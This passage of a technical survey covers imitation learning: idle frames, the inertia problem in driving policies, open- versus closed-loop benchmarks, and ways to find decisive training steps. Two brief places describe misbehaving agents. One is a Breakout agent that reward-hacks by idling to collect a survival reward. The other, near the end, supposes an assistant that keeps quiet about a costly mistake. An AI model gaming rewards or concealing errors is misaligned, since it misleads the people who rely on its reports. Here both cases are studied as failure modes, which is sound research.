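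Park and colleagues removed idle runs shorter than 20 steps and everything that happened during sleep, but kept the longer waits. This reduced idle actions from about 50% of the data to 3%. The trained policy's score, which summarizes how reliably it reaches 22 goals in the game, rose from 95.48 to 97.68 out of 100. The improvement is small and comes from one training run of each kind. They did not test a policy trained with no idle actions, so the benefit of keeping the longer, tactical waits is plausible but unmeasured.

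In Minecraft, the best filter removed the longer pauses and kept the shortest ones, whereas in Crafter the researchers removed short pauses and kept long ones. The Minecraft demonstrators were people, who may have left the room if they did nothing for a minute, while the Crafter demonstrator was an agent trained to survive, which doesn't take breaks. The length of a pause therefore doesn't show whether it matters unless one also knows who was pausing and why.

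### The ball that stays put in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. If the ball falls past the paddle, play stops until the player presses a button to release a new one. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, cloned policies for seven Atari games from ten demonstrations each. They found that a policy without randomness often gets stuck and, in Breakout, may fail to release a new ball. They don't report how many times this happened, and their demonstrator was a partly trained agent, not a skilled player.

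They fixed this by making the policy choose a random action at least 2% of the time in most of the games. Breakout has four actions, so a stuck policy presses the button about once in 200 steps, and one press is enough. Random actions work well here because the wrong ones do no harm while the ball is out of play. A robot about to insert a plug can tolerate less error, which may be why Chen and colleagues got better results from a nudge in a chosen direction than from noise.

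Brown and colleagues also used idleness as a negative example. Their full method infers a reward from ranked behavior and then trains a new agent to earn it. Sometimes the inferred reward was slightly positive just for staying alive, so the new agent stayed at the start screen and collected it. To prevent this, they added four recordings of 500 steps in which the player did nothing, and ranked them below everything else. They acknowledge that in a very risky game, doing nothing might be the best choice.

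The BASALT tasks, a set of Minecraft challenges, also depend on single actions. One key press ends the episode, and in one task the player takes the required picture by throwing one snowball. In a three-minute episode of 3,600 frames, the key press would take up one frame. Filtering out the 35% of frames that are idle would raise its share to 1 in 2,340. A policy that always takes the most likely action would still press the key only if it could see some sign that the task was finished.

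### How the four views fare

The weighting view fits the Diffusion Policy result best, since the arm almost never moved until 17% of the training frames were removed, after which it usually did. It doesn't explain why two other policies started every time when trained on the full recordings, or why the hand idled even though its training data contained no pauses. Acting on this view is also a mistake when the frames that look idle contain the precise movements.

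The correction view fits the three-fingered hand, which had left the situations it was trained on. It may also explain part of the trouble with the low-cost arm, because most tests used about half the light of the demonstrations. Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 attempts in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. SmolVLA hardly changed, with 36 starts in bright light and 32 in dim. But both arms froze at the starting position, before any mistake of their own could have put them in an unfamiliar situation.

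Useful waits have a reason that useless ones lack. A driver waits because of the light, and a Crafter agent because of the arrows, so a policy that connects the wait to its cause can keep the pause and still end it at the right time. On the low-cost arm, the operator's decision to begin was not visible in any image. SmolVLA and π0.5 were also given an instruction to pick up the green ball, while ACT was given none. SmolVLA still froze in almost half of its attempts, even though the instruction gave it a reason to act.

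More demonstrations made SmolVLA more successful once it started moving but barely helped it start. Among the attempts in which it did start, its success rate rose from 11% after 12 demonstrations to 71% after 200. It failed to start in 22 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 19 of 40 after 200. Each new demonstration added both an opening pause and a departure, so their proportions stayed the same. Neither network size nor pretraining seems to explain the failure to start, because ACT is a small network trained from scratch and it never froze.

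The pauses made freezing possible, but chance in training also affected how often it happened. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations with the same settings, but with different random seeds, failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten attempts.

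## Whether a lower average error means better driving when it matters

Driving is a good test of whether better average imitation leads to better decisions. Most miles are uneventful, and researchers have tested many driving models both against recordings of human driving and by having them drive in a simulator.

### The inertia problem

Cars can freeze like the robot arms that never set off. Driving researchers call this the inertia problem. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in the CARLA simulator to predict the controls from one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so the policy can learn to apply no throttle whenever the speed is zero. This is a case of causal confusion. The policy can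 become a copycat even without earlier images, because the current speed reveals what the driver was just doing.

The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a rule-based expert. They counted an inertia failure when the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before the time limit. The share of episodes that failed this way grew with the amount of data, and most of the best success rates came from policies trained on only 10 hours. All the recordings came from one simulated town, so extra hours added little variety. The result is therefore stronger evidence against adding more of the same data than against adding more varied data.

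A partial remedy was to train the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well, so that it would learn to detect things that affect speed, such as traffic lights and free space. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. Chance in training also affected the results. Of two models that differed only in their random seed, one crashed more often and the other tended to stop for no reason.

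### Thirty million examples and some invented mistakes

The self-driving car company Waymo had far more data. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy on about 30 million examples of real driving, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. The policy didn't have to learn to detect the road, traffic lights or other vehicles, because its input was a view from above with these already marked. When trained by imitation alone, the policy still got stuck behind cars parked on narrow streets, or hit them.

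They made four changes:

- They hid the car's past path in half of the training examples. Otherwise the policy could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, and would never stop when it drove by itself.
- They invented mistakes by moving the car up to half a meter along each axis and turning it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to the driver's route.
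- They added penalties for hitting things and leaving the road. The real recordings contained no collisions, so these penalties had little effect without the invented mistakes.
- They switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, which left only the penalties and some related losses.

Even the version with only the first change handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following. The versions differed in harder tests. When the car started off-center and at an angle before a bend, that version recovered in none of 20 scenarios. With the invented mistakes added, it recovered in half of them, and the full version recovered in all 20. The full version hit a parked car in 10% of scenarios, compared with about half for the others. It did worse behind a slow car, where it twice tried to go around and grazed the edge of the road.

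On 10,000 recorded examples, the version without invented mistakes or penalties predicted the driver's path more accurately than the full version, even though the full version drove far better. But when Bansal and colleagues displaced the car in the test examples as well, training on invented mistakes gave the lower error. An open-loop test can therefore detect poor recovery if it includes situations that call for recovery.

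### The nuScenes dispute

Later models that planned directly from camera images were mostly compared on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. The main score was the average distance between the planned path and the path the driver took over the next three seconds. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, a small network that used information such as the car's speed and past path but no camera images. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of camera-based methods.

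Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, traced this to the data, 73.9% of which is driving straight ahead. They built a similar network that used only the car's current motion and the driving command, without its past path. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two leading camera-based models, and added a measure of how often the planned path hits a curb.

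| Planner | Average error | Path hits a road user | Path hits a curb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Network given only motion and command | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, given images only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, given images and motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, given images only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, given images and motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
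| VAD, given motion and blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

The network with no view of its surroundings has the lowest average error in the table, and driving straight ahead has a lower average error than both models that rely on images alone. The curb column shows part of what this score misses. Blanking out the cameras raised VAD's error by only 9 cm, but giving VAD half the car's real speed as input raised the error to 3.19 m.

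Li and colleagues also found a case where the overall averages got worse but driving on turns improved. When they trained their own camera-based planner to recognize the road layout, its average error rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m, and its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. But on turns, which made up only 13% of the test scenes, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78%.

AD-MLP did poorly in closed-loop tests. On the Bench2Drive leaderboard it scores 18 out of 100 for driving, compared with 42 for VAD. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which recreates real traffic scenes in a simulator, it completed 1% of its runs. But on the recordings for that benchmark, which include a wider range of driving than nuScenes, AD-MLP also had the highest average error of the models tested. This supports the argument in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation*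 (2024) that open-loop tests are still useful, and that the real problem is the choice of test scenes and measures.

### Which open-loop scores predict driving

Even on more varied scenes, average error doesn't reliably show which of two good models drives better. On Bench2Drive's recordings, UniAD's average error is 0.73 m, and *MAPLE* (2026) lists a newer model, HiP-AD, at 0.69 m. The errors differ by only 4 cm, but UniAD's driving score is 46 and HiP-AD's is 87. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares error with driving score for seven models. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the numbers it lists give about −0.14. Both values are negative, as they should be if lower error goes with better driving, but with only seven models, either could be due to chance.

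Open-loop scores do better when they check what a planned path would lead to. The NAVSIM benchmark takes a four-second plan made from one recorded frame and calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the road, TTC for keeping a safe time gap, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A plan that drives off the road scores zero however close it stays to the driver's path on average. For eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop driving score.

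Progress was the best single predictor, at 0.83, while collision avoidance reached only 0.45. That makes sense if the models already avoid most collisions and differ more in how much progress they make. The researchers also say that one model fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth in closed loop because it was too cautious. This is doubtful, since it had a higher progress score than two of the models that overtook it. The sample is also small, with only eight published results.

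The size of the gap can also depend on the simulator. On another benchmark, nuPlan, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old drove better in closed loop than all the leading learned ones. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports a similar result but adds that the simulated traffic followed nearly the same rules as the winning planner, which may have given that planner an unfair advantage.

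### Failures by difficulty

An average over closed-loop tests can also hide rare failures, unless someone sorts the tests by difficulty. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a Waymo study that combined imitation with reinforcement learning, sorted its tests this way. Its training data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million ten-second segments.

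To grade the segments by risk, the researchers trained a classifier on about 5,600 that had led to a collision or near miss when one of Waymo's planners drove them in simulation, and 80,000 that had not. They used the classifier to estimate the risk of millions of other segments, then tested their policies on the riskiest 1%, 10% and 50%, and on a separate sample of all driving.

Their combined method chooses the policy that maximizes

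E[total reward] + λ E[log π(a | o)]

where the second term is ordinary cloning and λ sets its weight. The reward only penalizes coming within a meter of another vehicle or the road's edge, and the policy learns everything else about driving from the demonstrations. They compared this with cloning, with reinforcement learning alone, and with closed-loop imitation, which runs the policy in simulation and trains it until a second network can't tell its driving from a person's. The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road after training on the hardest tenth of the data.

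| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All driving | Distance covered relative to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

Compared with cloning, the combination reduced failures by 55% on the hardest 1% of driving, 42% on the hardest 10%, 35% on the hardest half and 23% overall. Compared with closed-loop imitation, it had 38% fewer failures on the hardest 1% but slightly more overall. The overall difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. The overall failure rate alone would therefore have given no reason to choose the policy that did best in the most dangerous scenes.

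The combination was also slower, covering 88% of the driver's distance. A car that never pulled away at a green light would hardly ever count as a failure in this study, so the failure rates mean little without the last column. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car drive faster without making it much less safe. The simulator is also flawed because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. In 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues examined for the combined method, a replayed road user hit the car after it had departed from the recorded drive.

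*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) drops imitation when choosing the car's speed and instead scores how safe each option is. Adding this method to UniAD raised its Bench2Drive emergency-braking score by 46.7 points and its traffic-sign score from 14.2% to 55.3%. In these situations, a late or missing change of speed decides the outcome. Always choosing the fastest safe speed instead of the middle one lowered overall success from 49.1% to 40.5%.

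### Training on the difficult scenarios

In the Waymo study, choosing the training data helped cloning about as much as adding the reward did. A policy cloned from all the data failed in 9.74% of the hardest 1% of scenarios. Cloning only the hardest 10% of the data reduced this to 5.79%, and also reduced failures on all driving from 4.35% to 3.64%. Cloning only the hardest 1% gave higher failure rates than cloning the hardest 10%, at 7.66% on the hardest scenarios and 6.85% on all driving.

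The classifier came from an earlier Waymo study, *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers found that in about half of a random sample of their recordings, nothing on the road was moving except Waymo's own car. This may explain why a policy trained on all 14,000 hours did no better than one trained on a random tenth of those hours. The first failed in 3.33% of test segments and the second in 3.28%.

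They then kept the amount of data at a tenth and changed which segments it contained:

- With only the easiest segments, collisions rose from 1.50% to 4.15%.
- With only the hardest, collisions fell to 1.23%, but the policy became worse at staying on the road and following its route in easy scenes.
- With a gradual shift, from equal shares of every difficulty at the start toward harder segments later, collisions fell to 1.25% and the policy still drove well in easy scenes. This version had the lowest overall failure rate, at 2.92%.

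This is loss reweighting applied to ten-second scenes instead of single steps. Like very steep weights on changepoints, it can leave the policy with too little practice at ordinary driving. Nobody has to find the decisive frame, but the method needs a record of where earlier planners got into trouble.

### Scaling studies that let the model drive

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo study, gives the best evidence that driving improves as average error falls. The researchers trained models of different sizes to predict how traffic moves, then used them to drive a simulated car. With more training compute, both the loss and the number of closed-loop failures fell. Each followed a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute cut failures by the same fraction.

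This is consistent with the nuScenes results. The Waymo models shared a design and differed in scale, so a lower loss meant that the same kind of model had learned more. On nuScenes, researchers compared models with different inputs, and a model could get a lower error by relying on the car's own motion. Average error seems to be a fair guide to progress within one family of models, as long as the larger ones don't do better by using a shortcut. Because of the inertia problem, though, even a single design can get worse with more data if the data are repetitive.

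A power law for all failures also doesn't show that rare kinds fall as fast as common ones. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests scaling in closed loop too, but its measure, the average distance a simulated car drives between failures, has the same limitation. The choice of added data still matters at scale. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones.

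### Datasets of rare events

Waymo has since released *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of such scenarios. Its 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in all, show situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. At that rate, collecting 12 hours of them from randomly chosen recordings would take at least 40,000 hours of driving. The dataset's metric is based on human raters' preferences between possible paths rather than on distance from the driver's path, because an unusual scene may have several good responses.

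*HERMES* (2026) adds descriptions of rare and risky situations to this dataset and uses a model that processes images and text to help a driving system take them into account. Both projects address the complaint that ordinary recordings contain too few of the situations that matter. But scoring a plan against a recording can't show whether the car would recover from its own small errors, even with better scenes and human raters.

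### Leading models that fail at simple turns

Those errors can matter in scenes that aren't rare. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six leading driving models on 269 ordinary turns in three simulators built from real recordings. On NAVSIM, where several of the models score close to human drivers, the four with published scores planned 86% to 95% of turns correctly. When all six models had to drive, they completed only 36% of turns on average, while replays of the human drivers completed 88% to 100%.

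The failures were mostly specific to turning. In one simulator, four models, including one the researchers trained themselves, completed 87% to 91% of straight stretches but only 33% to 56% of equally long turns. Overall closed-loop scores also partly obscured this weakness. In another simulator, two models both scored 0.46, although one completed 51% of its turns and the other 68%.

Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that reasons about the scene, still had trouble with turns. It completed 66% of them in the simulator its developers use, but 28% and 42% in the other two. In the simulator where it completed 42%, it stalled on 30%.

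Gao and colleagues traced many failures to small errors in the car's direction. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise completed. Moving it sideways by 5 cm almost never caused a failure. They also corrected each plan for the car's error in direction, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, compared with 3 when they made corrections of the same size in a random direction. A model usually steers back from such an error on a straight road, so a 2-degree deviation that has little effect there can make the car fail a turn at a junction.

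They then trained a lane-keeping model to turn. In one simulator, it completed 19% of turns at first, 51% after training on driving logs, and 76% after DAgger added corrections for situations the model's own driving had led to. Training on driving logs therefore accounted for more than half of the gain. Without the corrections, the final rate was 9 percentage points lower, so they explain only part of the remaining 25-point gain.

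Training on invented mistakes, which had helped ChauffeurNet, was less useful here. The researchers pushed the car off its line in junctions and trained the model on examples of returning to it. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without the new data. But when the car wasn't pushed, the extra training didn't help it complete more turns in any of the three simulators.

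## Whether decisive steps can be identified without measuring success

Any method that gives decisive steps more weight has to find them first. An action is decisive because of its effect on the outcome, so the direct way to identify one is to finish the task many times with and without it and compare the results. Most methods instead use signals that are easier to measure, such as how surprising a step is, how much the action changes, or whether a judge thinks the step matters. These signals help only to the extent that they correlate with the effect on the outcome.

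### A judge's opinion and surprise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, compared two of these signals on the same expert recordings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model as an agent on recordings from ten text environments. The tasks included shopping on a website, doing household chores in a simulation and looking up the weather with a software tool. They also tested the agent in four environments absent from the training data, such as spreadsheets and text adventure games.

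A stronger model, GPT-4o, read each expert run, summarized the plan behind it and marked at most 30% of the steps as critical. Its instructions described four kinds of critical step: making a plan, noticing key information, taking a decisive action and correcting an earlier mistake. Training computed the loss only on the marked steps and kept the others in the input as context.

For comparison, the researchers selected the 30% of steps with the highest perplexity, which measures how surprising a step is to the model before training:

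perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the step. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Steps that entered the loss | Ten training environments | Four new environments |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| All | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| 30% marked by the judge | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| 30% at random | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| 30% taken from the unmarked steps | 56.2 | 29.9 |
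| 30% with the most surprise | 53.2 | 22.1 |

Selecting by surprise gave the lowest scores of any training method, and in the new environments it left the agent worse than before training. Chen and colleagues explain that surprise reflects the expert's habits as well as a step's importance. An expert may phrase a routine step unusually, or search two cupboards in an order the model would not have chosen, although either order works. These choices make no difference to the result, and training on them mainly teaches the agent to sound like the expert. Boosting failed similarly in the driving experiments, where it kept raising the weight of frames that the policy got wrong.

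The changepoint score also measures surprise, yet it improved driving. The difference seems to be what information the predictor has. The changepoint score uses only previous actions, so it picks out steps that a policy with a camera can still learn to predict. Perplexity comes from a model that already has the full context, so the context may not contain the reason for a step with high perplexity. But a score based on change misses moments when the decisive action is to carry on, such as holding the brake while a pedestrian crosses.

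The judge's selection did better, but in most comparisons it had only a small advantage over random selection. With 30% of the steps, the judge's choice beat a random choice by 6.0 points in the training environments but by only 0.3 in the new ones. The advantage in the training environments was 1.3 points with 20% of the steps and 0.3 with 10%. Three of the ten training environments also had only 20 test tasks each, and five extra successes there account for 2.5 points of the 5.4-point gain over training on all steps. With two other base models, the gains over training on all steps were 3.0 and 1.5 points.

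The low score for the unmarked steps is better evidence that the judge's marks contain some information. When a weaker model was the judge and chose the steps, scores fell on all three tasks tested, by 12 points on one of them.

Chen and colleagues also let the untrained model take over right after each critical step. Its score rose from 54.8 to 76.4 in a grid world and from 18 to 44 in a maze. They conclude that the model can already handle the remaining steps. But starting later leaves less of the task to do, so the test should also include starts after unmarked steps for comparison.

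Steps that need no training are sometimes easier to recognize than those that do. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, trained a small model to choose which repair program to run next on a faulty plan. They kept only the runs that ended in a plan a checker accepted, then left out every choice that three simple rules already settle, such as stopping once the plan is valid. Stopping at the right time is decisive, but the model doesn't have to learn it because a rule determines when to stop.

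### Subtracting the surprise that training can't remove

Surprise would be a better guide without the part that comes from noise. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, tried to remove that part when training language models on web text. They first train a reference model on a small, carefully chosen dataset. Then they score each token in the large dataset by its excess loss:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

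Suppose a web page contains a random serial number. On one token of that number, the model's loss is 6 and the reference model's is 5.9, so the excess loss is 0.1. On a token in a worked equation, the losses are 3 and 0.5, so the excess is 2.5. Ranking tokens by excess loss therefore puts the equation token first, even though the model's own loss is higher on the serial number.

The method trains on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss and keeps the others as context. Lin and colleagues had found that 51% of tokens started training with a low loss and kept it, 11% kept a high loss throughout, and only 26% clearly improved.

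The method was applied to 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. Compared with training on every token, it raised the average score on nine tests from 21.6% to 38.1% for a model with about 1 billion parameters, and from 55.8% to 66.2% for one with 7 billion.

Much of this gain probably depends on the reference model's training data, which was half a billion tokens of curated and model-written mathematics. In another experiment, the reference model learned only from the same web pages, and the researchers selected tokens by its loss, its uncertainty or both. The smaller model then gained between 1.5 and 3.3 points.

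Excess loss identifies tokens that the model can still learn and that resemble good examples, but it can miss a decisive token that the reference model also predicts poorly. On the star-shaped graphs, a reference model trained in the ordinary way would guess the first branch, as the model in training does, so the excess would be about zero. The method would then give the only real decision on the path the same score as a token that both models predict well.

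### Uncertainty in the model's own reasoning

A different signal is available when a model learns from its own attempts. The entropy of its prediction measures how uncertain the model is before it picks a token:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of each possible next token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this on more than a million tokens of a model's answers to hard competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss. The most uncertain positions often held words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which can take the argument in a new direction. The most certain ones mostly completed words, code or formulas.

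They then trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers but updating only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model size | All tokens | Most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 66.6% | 70.7% |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. Training on the uncertain tokens also worked better with a Llama model, but Wang and colleagues consider that result less convincing because both versions scored low.

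Selecting uncertain steps may work better here than in the agent experiment because the model wrote the text itself, so the expert's habits can't influence the selection. The method also still measures success, since each update depends on whether the final answer was correct. Entropy only determines which tokens get the credit or blame.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added the comparison with random tokens. In one experiment, training on a random 20% of tokens preserved 97.8% of the accuracy from training on all of them. In another, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 34.4 when trained on all tokens, 34.4 on the most uncertain 20% and 33.7 on a random 20%. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues also found almost no gain at this size. These results don't establish whether random tokens would do as well in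 the larger models, where Wang and colleagues found real gains.

Li and colleagues prefer to measure how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text when it writes a token. Training only on the 20% of tokens with the widest attention collapsed in five of eight runs. Keeping all the tokens and gradually shifting weight from those with narrow attention to those with wide attention raised the average from 34.4 to 37.4. This suggests softer weights are safer than discarding most tokens. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) also keeps the low-entropy tokens, but trains them under different constraints from the high-entropy ones.

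A model can be uncertain about a token that has little effect on whether its answer is right. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that entropy is high at both the beginning and the end of an answer. Replacing uncertain tokens near the beginning changed how often the answer was right, while replacing those near the end had little effect. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports that failed answers contain more high-entropy tokens than successful ones, whereas the low-entropy tokens look nearly the same in both. That fits the idea that outcomes diverge at uncertain points, but a model may also become uncertain because it has already made a mistake.

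High-entropy positions also tend to produce low-probability tokens, and *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) warns that emphasizing these tokens too strongly can make training unstable. It proposes judging how surprising a token is relative to the entropy at its position. *GMTS* (2026) instead selects tokens by the size of their gradient, which measures how strongly each token would change the model. Many of the cliff tokens were confident mistakes, which none of these scores would reliably find.

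### Measuring the effect by resampling

Resampling measures a step's effect directly. The learner tries to complete the task many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If it succeeds 40% of the time from before an expert's step and 85% from after it, the step raises the learner's chance of success by 45 percentage points.

With n attempts from each point, the standard error of that difference is

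√(0.40 × 0.60 / n + 0.85 × 0.15 / n)

For n = 20, the standard error is about 0.136, or 13.6 percentage points, so the 95% range for the effect runs from about 18 to 72 points. Twenty attempts are enough to show that this step matters, but only roughly how much. With five attempts, the standard error would be 27 points.

Small samples also produce false alarms. If a filler step leaves the chance of success at 50%, the success rates of two batches of 20 attempts will still differ by 20 percentage points or more about 27% of the time. A run with 50 such steps would produce around 13 false alarms.

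Testing every step of a 50-step run takes 20 attempts from each of 50 starting points, or 1,000 attempts. If each attempt takes as many steps as the expert had left, the number of steps is

20 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 25,500

which is 510 times the length of the original run. For 2,000 runs, that comes to 51 million steps. A judge would need about 2,000 calls, one for each run.

The pivotal token search in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* reduces the number of attempts needed by repeatedly splitting a solution in half. It estimates the chance of success at both ends of a segment and stops if the two are close. Otherwise it splits the segment and repeats the comparison on each half, until it reaches a single token. If one step out of 50 causes the whole change in the chance of success, the search takes about seven batches of 20 attempts, or 140 attempts instead of 1,000. But if one step raises the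 chance of success from 40% to 85% and a later one lowers it back to 40%, the estimates at the two ends match and the search can miss both steps.

The search also needs answers that a program can check, and a learner that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The Microsoft researchers used only questions that their model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. The estimated effect of a step also depends on the learner. Suppose the right action leads to success 85% of the time and any other action always fails. If the learner already takes the right action 95% of the time, taking it raises the chance of success by only 4 points, from 81% to 85%. The test then misses this decisive step because the learner rarely gets it wrong. This makes the test useful for choosing what to train but poor for listing every decisive step.

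The researchers turned each pivotal token into a training pair. Given the same preceding text, the model learned to prefer a token that raised its chance of success over one that lowered it. Comparing complete solutions can reward the wrong token. In the solution that the word "negative" had rescued, a later token made a correct answer less likely again. Because the final answer was still correct, training on the whole solution would have strongly encouraged that later token, which the model had given a probability of only 12%.

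Often neither token in a pair is a mistake. In one example, two ways of clearing the fractions from an equation are equally valid, but the model finishes correctly more often after using one of them.

After this training, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 53.6% on graduate-level science questions and from 77.1% to 80.5% on a mathematics test. Training on complete answers ranked by a judge, without the pivotal tokens, gave scores of 52.4% and 77.6%. The two kinds of training used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing single tokens.

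Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, used resampling for agents that shop online, query databases and do simulated household tasks. At each step of an expert run, the agent tried its own action. The researchers then compared the agent's results over five attempts when it continued from its own action and when it continued from the expert's. If the expert's action led to a clearly better result, they trained the agent to prefer it.

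Xiong and colleagues' method earned an average reward of 69.4, compared with 60.6 for plain imitation and 66.4 for a method that compares only complete successful and failed runs. Finding the individual steps therefore added about three points over comparing complete runs. The margin that counted as "clearly better" had to differ by task, from 0.01 for shopping to 0.5 for household tasks. To reduce the number of attempts needed, they also trained a model to predict the value of a step.

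Chen and colleagues compared their judge with resampling on two tasks. Training on the judge's steps gave scores of 78.9 and 60.0, compared with 78.6 and 60.0 for steps found by resampling. The similar scores are encouraging for the judge, but resampling was a weak standard because it used only five attempts per point. Its estimates were often 0 for early steps and 1 for later ones, so it marked few steps as critical. The comparison also covers only the agents' final scores, which can match even if the two methods chose different steps.

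By one estimate, resampling 2,000 runs of 25 steps would take at least 650,000 model calls. That covers one attempt from each step, so five attempts per step would take about 3.25 million.

### What each signal needs and misses

| Signal | What it needs | What it gets wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the action | Recorded actions | Misses decisions to carry on; can pick out slips | Very low |
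| Surprise given the full context | Recordings and a trained model | Picks out the expert's habits and noise | One pass over the data |
| Excess loss | A reference model trained on good examples | Misses choices that the reference model can't predict | Training the reference model, then scoring the data |
| Entropy | The learner's own attempts | Misses confident mistakes; picks out harmless uncertainty | Very low once the attempts exist |
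| A judge's opinion | A strong model that understands the task | Depends on the judge; may miss effects that the text doesn't show | About one call per run |
| Resampling | A task that can restart midway and a way to check success | Noisy with few attempts; uninformative if the learner always fails or always succeeds | About 1,000 attempts for a 50-step run |

These methods could be combined by having a judge mark the decisive steps in all the runs and thoroughly resampling a few runs. Comparing the results would show how many of the marked steps change the outcome and how many decisive steps the judge missed. Fully testing twenty 50-step runs would take 20,000 attempts, compared with two million for all 2,000 runs.

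Resampling is practical for text and in simulators that can return to an earlier state. Even there, Chen and colleagues could not resample in some environments because every restart set a new goal. With a physical robot, someone would have to put the arm and every object back in place before each attempt. Testing one 50-step demonstration would take 1,000 attempts, compared with 1,340 for Cowling's whole study. With physical robots, a person's decision to take over may be the more practical label, even if it sometimes comes too late.

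## What the failure means for learning values from behavior

Resampling can find a decisive step because someone can check whether the task succeeded. A system learning a person's values from behavior has no such check, because those values would define success. Its data may also include very few of the choices that reveal those values.

Suppose an accountant makes 1,000 recorded choices at work. In 999 of them, the accountant enters invoices, answers clients or prepares reports. In the other, they find and report an old mistake of their own that has cost a client money and that nobody else has noticed. An accountant who cared only about reputation would have made the same 999 choices and kept quiet about the mistake.

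A learner that copies the 999 ordinary choices picks up the accountant's skill, habits and tone. But those choices don't determine what it would do if it found a mistake, because they fit an accountant who reports mistakes and one who keeps quiet equally well. The omission is also harder to notice than most of the failures described so far. Anyone can see that a car hasn't moved at a green light, but the accounts look normal when an assistant keeps quiet about a mistake.

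### The robot that copies only the failures

Copying can also go wrong when the learner's abilities differ from the person's. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this problem in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. The essay considers an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. This design is attractive mainly because the system should never do anything the user wouldn't, which would be a simple way to rule out most catastrophes.

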